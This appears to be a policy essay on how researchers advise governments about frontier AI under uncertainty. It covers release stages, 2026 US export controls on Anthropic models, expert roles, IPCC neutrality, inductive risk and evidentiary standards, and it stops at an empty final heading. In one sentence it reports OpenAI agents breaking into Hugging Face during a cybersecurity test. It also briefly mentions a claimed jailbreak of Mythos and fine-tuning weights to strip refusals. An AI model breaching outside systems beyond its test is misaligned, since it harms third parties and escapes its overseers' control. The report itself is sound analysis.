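# Advising governments on frontier AI under uncertainty: evidence, realism and restraint

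## What governments decide about frontier AI and what they know when they decide

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write text and software, analyse images and carry out long tasks for users. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train these systems and replace them faster than outside researchers can study them. Governments therefore have to decide whether to test, delay or regulate systems whose abilities and effects nobody has fully measured. Researchers try to inform those decisions with experiments, forecasts, incident records and literature reviews. They disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts, and about whether advice should assume that development will continue.

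### Models, weights and stages of release

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a review that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can then power many different applications. Because the definition of a frontier model is relative, the models that meet it change quickly. The report's examples from March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, none of which would count as a frontier model at the end of 2026.

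Laws need a more stable threshold for which models they cover, and governments have chosen different ones. California's SB 53, a 2025 disclosure law, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, a tenth as much. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the National Security Agency decide which models count, using a classified test of their skill at cyberattack. Bommasani and colleagues regard such thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and they advise governments to keep the ability to change both the metric and the cutoff.

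A developer is the company that trains a model. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The company owns these weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware and train it further, for instance to remove its refusals, so how far a developer can undo a release depends mostly on who holds the weights.

Developers usually release a model in stages. During internal use, only the developer's staff and automated systems run the model. The developer may then open it to a few partners, such as security firms, and later to the public through a website or a programming interface. At all these stages the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can switch the model off. A developer can also publish the weights for download, as DeepSeek did with R1, but no one can recall them after that.

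In the first half of 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a group of key partners because it was skilled at exploiting security flaws, KEYT reported, and then released Fable 5 as a version safe for general use. On 12 June, a Commerce Department letter placed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls that barred all foreign nationals. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Two weeks later, the department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on 30 June, allowing public access to Fable 5 to resume the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter would not have affected copies already on other people's machines.

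Even decisions described as reversible can't always be fully undone. After a developer withdraws a model, users keep whatever it made for them, including any list of software flaws. If someone steals unreleased weights, the effect is close to publishing them. SB 53 therefore requires developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights and govern internal use, as the law firm Latham & Watkins highlights in its summary. Internal use can also affect people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to an August account by the evaluation group METR.

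### The decisions, and who can make them

Governments most often have to decide whether to test a system before release, and the hard part is whether developers may decline. Under the executive order, they may. A company can choose to give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before its first outside partners get it, and the order rules out using the scheme as a basis for mandatory licensing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a voluntary scheme can miss problems if a major developer stays out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The government's own capacity is also limited. Its small testing centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026), had no permanent leader in November and had stopped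 publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Governments can also ask a company to delay a release. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause its June release, and sent the export-control letter because that failed. Export law governs who may receive a technology, so officials were improvising when they used it to gain time for safety work. This shows how few other options they had once the company refused.

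Requiring disclosure is a milder step. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), SB 53 requires certain developers to publish a safety framework and to post a report before a new frontier model reaches third parties. They must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office and report critical safety incidents. These requirements don't stop a release, but they can leave officials better informed before the next one.

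Liability rules decide who pays when a model causes harm. One option is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Courts judge the developer's conduct after the harm occurs, and no official has to approve a model in advance. California's legislators dropped liability provisions before passing SB 53, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). A year later, US Senate negotiators wanted a federal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models in a draft that would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

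The most far-reaching decision is whether to limit the pace of development, for example by capping the computing power used in training or by ordering a halt. The US government has so far chosen the opposite. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a one-page White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but President Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slower development, signed it and told reporters that it was only a start.

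Legal powers over these decisions differ a good deal from place to place. As of December 2026:

- In the United States, CAISSI and other agencies test models that developers choose to share, and the Commerce Department can restrict foreign access through export controls, but no federal agency licenses releases.
- In California, the state can compel large developers to disclose their safety practices and incidents, and its attorney general can seek fines from those that do not.
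- In the European Union, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, order its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines.
- In the United Kingdom, the government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to hold one back.
- In China, the Cyberspace Administration requires providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register before they offer them to the public.

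Of these, only the EU and China have a standing power to keep a general-purpose model from the public. California may move closer to them. Governor Newsom, who vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, ordered state agencies on 18 September 2026 to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, his office announced next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

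### Three separate uncertainties

Anyone making these decisions is unsure of at least three things: what current systems can do, how fast they will improve, and what a policy would achieve. People often argue about all three at once, which makes it hard to tell what new evidence has settled.

A government can test a model and still be unsure what it can do. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that, according to people close to the Fable affair, agencies within the department that restricted the model had tested it and approved it for launch days before its release. The department then reversed course because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had got round the model's safeguards. Even careful testers can miss an attack that an outsider thinks of. Anthropic replied that rival systems, including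 OpenAI's, could show the same capability. The earlier approval did not settle whether the safeguards held or whether the model gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere, so officials had to judge both.

The pace of improvement matters most for rules that take effect later. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that on 9 September 2026 Newsom signed a law that gives a state agency until 1 January 2029 to set up a registry of AI auditors, and from that date bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers. Whether 2029 is soon enough depends on what models can do by then. Bommasani and colleagues found that experts disagree on whether developers can build artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks), when they might, and how long it would take to spread. If progress is fast, the registry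 could open well after the systems that most need auditing are in wide use. The long lead time would look sensible if progress is slower, because auditing standards are immature.

Even a government that understood the models perfectly could be unsure what a policy would do. An official told Axios in June that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own security. The controls applied to foreigners, but Americans lost access as well. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the controls ended after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government. Whether they made a serious attack less likely depends partly on whether Anthropic was right about its rivals. If it was, an attacker could have used another company's model throughout the 18 days, and the controls achieved little beyond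 the new safeguards. If it was wrong, the delay may have helped a great deal. The effects of the audit laws, which no one has applied yet, are also uncertain. The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, told legislators to expect a patchwork of conflicting rules, while OpenAI supported the measures.

Different research addresses each of these uncertainties. Tests and experiments measure present abilities, and forecasts estimate the pace of change. For the effects of policy, the best available evidence often comes from other fields; Bommasani and colleagues drew on the histories of the internet, consumer products and energy regulation. Evidence about one uncertainty does not resolve the others, so an alarming test result, even if correct, does not show that a law proposed in response would work.

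### How long the evidence takes

Careful studies are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and some without. The models dated from mid-2025. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Google had since released Gemini 3.

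Expert reports take about as long or longer. Newsom requested the California review in September 2024, and the reviewers circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final version on 17 June, nine months after the request. By then Anthropic had released the successor to the Claude model that the reviewers had listed as a frontier example. A 40-member United Nations scientific panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027.

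Statutes take even longer. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) on 7 January 2025, Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a client alert from the law firm Goodwin (2025). A disclosure law in a single state therefore took almost a year, even though the same legislature had already debated the subject at length in 2024.

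By contrast, Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis counted them in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), when the fourth came out on 18 November. Even the 30-day federal review looks long at that pace. If all four models had gone through it, at least two of the reviews would have overlapped.

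The count of releases overstates how quickly knowledge goes out of date, because several of those models belong to one family and four releases amount to fewer than four generations. How long a result stays useful also depends on what it shows. If an experiment shows that a model gives dangerous help, later models with the same training and weaker or equal safeguards will probably give it too, so the finding keeps much of its value. A reassuring result goes out of date sooner. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on their core set of tasks, but that is weak evidence about a model released a year later. Legal duties to publish, report and keep records stay useful longer than either kind of finding, because they do not depend on what any particular model can do.

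Governments can act quickly. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 within about a week of its release, but it did so based on one company's claim and despite its own agencies' approval. No trial or expert review could have produced findings in that time. The UN panel described the opposite danger, that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear (United Nations, 2026). Researchers call this the evidence dilemma.

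## Policy-relevant research and how it differs from advocacy

An official facing the evidence dilemma can ask a researcher what the evidence shows, or what the government should do. Research is policy-relevant if it bears on a decision governments face, and policy-prescriptive if its author recommends a particular option. Many scientific advisers try to be relevant without being prescriptive. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can keep values out of their work, even when they recommend nothing.

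### Four roles for experts

The political scientist Roger Pielke gave the best-known account of what experts can do for decision-makers. *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of his book *The Honest Broker* (Pielke, 2007), argues that scientists choose among four roles and that the choice has consequences. A pure scientist publishes findings and has no dealings with those who might use them. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate uses evidence to argue for one option. An honest broker sets out the range of options and what each would do, and may add new ones. In a later newsletter series of the same name, Pielke compares the broker to a travel website, which shows people where they could go and leaves the choice to them.

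The roles come from two disagreements, one about democracy and one about science. According to a review in American Scientist, Pielke associates James Madison with the view that scientists are one interest group among many, and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider with the view that experts should clarify the options for others. Pure scientists and issue advocates fit Madison's view, while arbiters and brokers fit Schattschneider's. On science, pure scientists and arbiters assume that researchers can establish the facts first and then hand them over, while advocates and brokers think that the way people will use research has to shape it from the start.

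The best role for an expert in a decision depends on how far people share values and how uncertain the facts are. In the chapter *Values* (2007), Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with a dispute over abortion. Nearly all the people in the tornado's path want to survive, so they mainly need to know where it is heading, and an arbiter can help them. In the abortion dispute, people disagree about what matters, and no medical finding can determine what they should do. Pielke recommends advocates or brokers for such disputes and for cases where the science itself is contested. He regards open advocacy as noble but objects to stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert presents a preference as if it followed from the science alone.

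An invented AI case shows how the roles differ. Suppose that a government testing centre recruits 100 novices for a harmless laboratory task that stands in for one step in making a biological weapon. Half of them work with a new AI model and half without it. Twelve of the 50 succeed with the model and six of the 50 without it, a difference of 12 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences compatible with the data) runs from about −3 to +27 points. The test can't rule out that the model would help a novice a great deal, or that it would not help at all. An official has to decide whether to ask the developer to delay release, and each expert sends a two-sentence memo:

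- From the pure scientist: Our paper on the trial is now public, with the full data. We take no position on how anyone should use it.
- From the science arbiter: You asked whether the model helps novices with this task, and our best estimate is a gain of 12 points, with a plausible range from −3 to +27. A trial four times as large would roughly halve the width of that range.
- From the issue advocate: Ask the developer to hold this model back until a larger trial has ruled out serious help to novices. A few months' delay costs far less than a biological attack.
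- From the honest broker: You could accept release as planned, ask for stronger filters on biology questions, ask the developer to admit only vetted users, or seek a delay for a larger trial. Release gives everyone the benefits now at an unknown risk, filters and vetting lower the risk but burden legitimate researchers, and delay buys better evidence at a cost to all users.

Another advocate could use the same data to argue for release, since the difference is not statistically significant. The arbiter's memo is enough if officials already agree on how large a gain would justify a delay; otherwise they will read the same range and still disagree. The broker needs to know things that a trial of novices can't show, such as how well filters work and whether rival models give the same help. Few people know all of that, and everyone has biases, so Pielke thinks committees make better brokers and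 arbiters than individuals. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses the advocate and broker roles to interpret public comments on US AI rules.

The broker also decides which options to list. The memo above omits stricter screening of DNA orders, which might protect people regardless of what the model can do, and a halt to training more capable models. An official who read only that memo might not notice either omission.

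### Relevant but not prescriptive

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has the most influential rule for advice of this kind. The IPCC aims to provide "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" information (IPCC, 2010). Under its principles, reports should be neutral on policy, though they may deal objectively with factors that matter to particular policies. By this rule, the testing centre could estimate what filters or a delay would achieve, but could not tell the official which to choose. The UN General Assembly adopted nearly the same wording for its AI panel in 2025.

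The IPCC did not start with a clear boundary between policy-relevant research and advocacy. Mahony recounts in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that an IPCC working group debated policy alternatives for the first report, in 1990. Several developing countries objected, partly because participants from richer countries outnumbered theirs. Governments then set up a separate committee to negotiate the climate treaty, which made it easier for the IPCC to present itself as a scientific body.

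Disputes over the boundary continued. The treaty commits governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate, and the 2001 report included a diagram, known as the burning embers, to help them judge what was dangerous. Its colours showed how much warming was expected to cause various kinds of harm. As Mahony relates, a US government reviewer objected that even implying there was enough evidence to judge danger came too close to prescription. Other reviewers thought the diagram put the onset of danger too late. When the chapter was revised for the next report, a US reviewer again found it too normative, while a German one wanted it to engage more with the proposed 2°C limit. AI evaluators face the same difficulty whenever they label a test result "high risk", because the label combines a measurement with a view of how much risk is too much.

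A report can also steer governments without recommending anything. Many scenarios in the IPCC's fifth assessment met temperature targets by assuming heavy use of a largely unproven technology, which burns plant matter for energy and stores the carbon underground. The IPCC did not tell governments to adopt it, but Mahony notes that it increasingly appeared in national plans afterwards, and that critics feared more radical options would drop out of consideration. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of *The Honest Broker* in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Pielke accuses the IPCC of stealth issue advocacy for slipping assumptions into its analysis. AI scenarios could have a similar effect if they all assume continued development or all assume a halt is feasible.

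The rule is still useful because keeping "should" out of the text makes it easier for governments with opposed interests to endorse the same account of the evidence. But even authors who follow it strictly choose which outcomes to measure and which options to compare, so readers need to see those choices too.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Officials may ignore even careful, neutral advice. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, looked for the reasons in water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. Their journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they secure three qualities at once:

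- Credibility means that users find the information scientifically and technically sound. In the novice trial, this depends on matters such as random assignment and the number of participants.
- Salience means that the information bears on a choice the user actually faces. A trial of last year's model, or one that ends after the release, has little.
- Legitimacy means that users regard the process as fair and respectful of their concerns. The developer might doubt it if a competitor designed the task, and the public might if the developer did.

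Advice can fail if it falls seriously short on any one of these. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which its intended users largely ignored because the questions it addressed were of little interest to them. Trying to improve one quality can also damage another. If officials help design the novice trial, it is more likely to answer their question, but critics may suspect that politics shaped the result.

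All three qualities are judgements by an audience, so a study can have them and still be wrong. Heink, Marquard and colleagues also complain that the concepts are vague and have several meanings, in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces* (2015). The test helps explain why officials use some advice and ignore other advice. It doesn't separate research from advocacy, because officials can also find an advocate's memo credible, salient and legitimate.

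### Whether advice can be free of values

The arbiter and the IPCC both rely on a division of labour in which scientists establish facts and governments supply the values. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this division fails within science itself. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
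2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one may be wrong.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as scientists.

Rudner points out that people rightly demand more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

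In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, she argued that scientists run this risk when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. A stricter threshold for statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but more missed harms. Reducing both errors requires a better test, such as one with more subjects.

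The novice trial shows how much can depend on the threshold. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the centre would report no significant help from the model, but at 20% it would report that the model helps. Before that, someone had to decide who counted as a novice and whether a nearly finished task counted as a success. Officials who see only the headline result can't correct for those decisions, which is one reason Douglas rejects the view that scientists can leave the consequences of error for the users of their work to consider. In her view, the horror of a biological attack can affect how much evidence a scientist should demand before calling the model safe. But she does not treat values as evidence, and that horror does not make it any more likely that the model helped the novices.

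Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses*, denied the first premise. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and an error can have different consequences in each, so no single threshold for accepting it suits them all. On this view, scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave acceptance to the people who act. Rudner had anticipated this reply, writing that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which requires a judgement of its own.

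In the novice trial, reporting only probabilities helps, but those probabilities depend on the analyst's starting assumptions. An analyst who starts with no view about the size of the effect would estimate about a 60% chance that the model raises the success rate by more than 10 points. One who expects small effects, with a bell curve that puts two-thirds of the probability within 5 points of zero, would estimate about 6%. Evidence from earlier trials may favour one starting point, so the choice need not be a moral one. If that evidence is thin, though, someone has to decide which number to put in the memo, knowing what an official is likely to do with it. The trial also gives no estimate of the probability that success on the stand-in task would carry over to a real weapon.

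In 2013, the philosopher Gregor Betz proposed an alternative that does not require a probability. Scientists can weaken a claim until the evidence puts it beyond reasonable doubt, by giving a range, saying that an outcome is possible, or stating what follows from a particular threshold. Betz argued that claims hedged in this way can be as secure as the everyday facts policymakers already rely on, such as the toxicity of plutonium. He was defending the ideal of value-free science, partly because he thought elected institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should set a society's goals.

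The centre could follow this advice by reporting that its data are compatible with a gain of up to 27 points on this task, and that it tested no other task. It could also repeat the analysis under several thresholds and definitions of success and publish all the results. Whether those statements are true doesn't depend on anyone's values. But the centre could truthfully write either "we found no significant help" or "we cannot rule out serious help", and an official would probably respond differently to each. The second sentence alone also gives an official little reason to treat this model differently, because small trials of harmless models would often fail to rule out serious help too.

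Betz's reply therefore works better for individual statements than for a whole study, where researchers still choose what to measure and which true statement to put first. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, argues more modestly that scientists should minimise the influence of non-scientific values when they accept or reject claims, even if they can't exclude it. The centre could do much of this by agreeing the threshold with officials before the trial and publishing the alternatives. Rudner would probably have approved, since he thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgements. Neither his argument nor Douglas's requires an adviser to recommend an option, because deciding how much evidence to demand for a claim about the model doesn't settle what to do about the model.

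### When more research deepens a dispute

In 2004 Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argued that better evidence can drive the sides of a policy dispute further apart, though advisers often hope it will bring them together. Complex problems give researchers many things to measure, and each side can find sound results that suit its values. Disciplines also differ in what they look for. A plant geneticist may see a modified crop mainly as a way to feed people, while an ecologist sees a possible threat to wild species, and their findings do not combine into a single answer. Further research gives both sides more results to cite and raises new uncertainties for opponents to exploit. Sarewitz concluded that people should argue openly about values first, and then ask science to help with the goals they have chosen.

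A larger novice trial might not settle the disagreement either. Even if it narrowed the range to between 5 and 19 points, microbiologists could dispute whether the task was the hard part of making a weapon, security researchers could reply that few novices want to make one, and economists could estimate how much medical research a delay would hold up. All of them might be right, and an official who gives little weight to rare disasters would still disagree with one who gives them a great deal.

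But Sarewitz studied long-running controversies, so his cases left out disputes that evidence settled quickly. They show that research can inflame a conflict over values, but not how often it does. Some arguments about AI are about facts rather than values, such as whether rival systems could match the models that the US government restricted in June 2026. Testers could have checked that by trying the same attack on the rival systems, and both sides had reason to care about the result.

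### Yoshua Bengio's two roles

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, both assesses the evidence and campaigns. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises research for governments and makes no policy recommendations. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), says that the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's AI panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

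As a campaigner, Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. He continued to take public positions after becoming the report's chair later that year. In August 2024 he and three other scholars urged California's leaders to pass the stricter bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely.

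Pielke's account allows this combination. His roles describe what someone does on a particular occasion, and he wants committees to do the arbitrating and brokering, so a panel can summarise evidence while its chair advocates elsewhere under his own name. It would become stealth advocacy if the panel chose findings to suit the chair's preferences and presented the result as plain science. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* describes another role, the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", who admits to serving particular interests and values but tries to help people solve a problem together without narrowing their choices. This role fits a chair who is open about his views and still helps his opponents use the evidence. It fits the letters less well, because their signatories ask for particular outcomes.

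The IPCC's formula covers what a report contains but doesn't settle what the panel's chair may sign. This has caused the IPCC trouble. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and warned that leaders who strayed into advocacy could only hurt the panel's credibility. When the UN's AI panel released its first assessment, the UN publicly separated advocacy from presenting the findings. In the *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (United Nations, 2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait", then left the co-chairs to present the findings. An audience that knows Bengio's views may not notice that the instruction came from a politician rather than the panel.

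According to Cash and colleagues, each audience's reaction is what matters. Officials who favour rapid development may doubt that a panel led by a prominent campaigner is fair, even if they find no error in its text. Others may pay more attention to the panel because he leads it. Experiments on whether advocacy reduces public trust in scientists have had mixed results, so nobody can assume that the net effect is harmful.

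The argument from the consequences of error gives a reason to prefer an adviser whose values are known. Bengio's letters show that he worries more about wrongly calling a system safe than about wrongly calling it dangerous. A chair who had signed nothing might lean just as far in either direction without readers knowing. For Jeffrey and Betz, research and advocacy can stay separate if the panel states probabilities and hedged findings in the report and Bengio keeps his own judgement of what to do about them for the letters. Reviewers who disagree with Bengio can check whether the panel required stronger evidence for reassuring findings than for alarming ones, and whether it explained why.

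## How much evidence to require before acting

Officials may disagree about whether the evidence about a model is strong enough to act on, even when an adviser has stated exactly how strong it is. An evidentiary standard is how strong the evidence must be before people consider a given government action justified. The argument for setting this standard according to how much harm an error would do applies to government decisions as well as to science. For example, a mayor may evacuate a town because of a flood that probably won't come. But people who accept this argument still disagree about where to set the standard for frontier AI.

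### The evidence dilemma and its ancestor

Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which waiting too long is dangerous, but a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described an older version of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he argued that people can control a technology early on but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his best-known line on the subject: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

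Collingridge had in mind technologies such as the car, which people gradually built their lives and industries around. Frontier AI can also become hard to control gradually, as businesses come to depend on it, but a developer can make a model hard to control within hours by publishing its weights.

His remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. When that cost is unknown, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs and keeping alternatives open. By this test, offering a model through a website is better than publishing its weights. The test also applies to regulation, where a rule that expires after two years is easier to correct than a permanent licensing agency.

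Some regulators have managed this dilemma. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), reviewed about four decades of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists understand. Nobody could calculate the risks of nuclear power precisely, but a few expert organisations ran the plants and there was little opposition to several layers of protection. Biologists paused some early genetic engineering experiments while they assessed the danger, and the pause held because the research community was small and relied on public funding.

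Regulators had more trouble when scientists had only just discovered how a harm occurred, as with the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. They also struggled when the harm depended on how people used a versatile technology. Parson lists AI among the technologies so loosely defined that rules may easily cover too much or too little. Frontier AI does resemble the successful cases he describes in one respect, which is that only a few companies train the leading models. Governments can therefore apply controls at a small number of places, as long as those companies keep the weights to themselves.

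### The case for a high standard

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, gave the best-known argument for requiring strong evidence. The seventeen researchers published it on 24 September 2024, while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, California's first major frontier AI bill. Set out in steps, with the third left implicit in the original, the argument is:

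1. Researchers understand little about how AI models work or how they could harm society.
2. A significant law that rests on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.
3. Such a mistake costs more when the policy is "highly committal", meaning that it binds the government to a costly course that is hard to reverse.
4. Research can improve the understanding, especially research on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what tools such as search engines already make possible.
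5. Before adopting a highly committal policy, governments should therefore require strong evidence of the risks it addresses.

The argument also holds only if research produces results before the harm occurs. Bommasani and colleagues partly recognise this, since they expect much more powerful and risky models in the near future. They ask for early warning systems that combine laboratory tests with monitoring of real use, and for a blueprint that matches possible findings to candidate responses. People who disagree about how likely a large AI-enabled cyberattack is might still agree in advance on what to do if a model shows a particular skill. But Bommasani and colleagues never say how strong the evidence should be or which policies count as highly committal, and most of the later dispute is about those two questions.

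Newsom vetoed SB 1047 five days later. The bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to safeguard against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by the cost and scale of their training, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any California law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

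Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for proactive guardrails, so he was not asking for proof that harm had occurred. His standard would allow a government to act on a well-supported forecast, though he didn't say what would make one good enough. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he asked Fei-Fei Li, one of the seventeen researchers, and other experts to work on the missing analysis. That request led to the California report.

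The bill's supporters denied that it lacked evidence. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, said in a California State Senate press release that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks as real and rapidly increasing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024), wrote that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having, disclosing and following a safety policy. If he was right, the bill was less committal than its opponents believed and needed less evidence by Bommasani and colleagues' own principle, though the new board fits his description less well. The two sides therefore disagreed both about what the bill would do and about how dangerous AI was.

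### Whether a small chance of disaster is enough

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan, another of the seventeen, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor reject an argument often made for restrictions, that even a small chance of an enormous loss justifies action. Car insurers can justify a probability with data on past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from records and physics. But no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI, and nobody has a reliable model of how it would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard the published estimates, which differ by orders of magnitude, as guesses.

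Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy can't legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Those who want a restriction therefore bear the burden of proof, and a guess can't meet it. They compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. In such arguments, a large enough loss makes almost any probability above zero seem to justify almost any policy.

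A reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reply does not refute their point about legitimacy. But people exposed to the risk could make a similar complaint, since companies are imposing it on them based on a contested belief that it is small. To decide between the two complaints, a government still has to judge how large the risk might be.

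In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments pursue resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. Their examples include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws before attackers do. They call many of these policies "no regret" because they expect them to help whatever AI turns out to be like.

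They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Officials could fund research on how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report on use and failures, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would help them decide. When officials compare policies, they could consider what they would learn from each, alongside its other benefits and drawbacks.

Some policies can't satisfy everyone, such as encouraging developers to publish their models' weights. This may spread power more widely and help defenders, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still recommend it, cautiously and for now. Their recommendation depends on how likely they think such a system is, even though they have argued that nobody can reliably estimate that probability.

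In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose a sliding standard. An intervention needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't occurred, burdens companies rather than the people who would misuse their products, or bypasses the normal process of government. The standard rises with each of these features. The export controls that shut down access to Fable 5 a few weeks later arguably had all three. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restricting access can provide more than a few months' delay, because models with public weights are close behind the leading ones. They accept that testing before release could give defenders useful time and that the US government has invested too little in resilience. A few months' delay would help a lot, but only if defenders used it to repair vulnerable systems.

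### Why waiting may not produce the evidence

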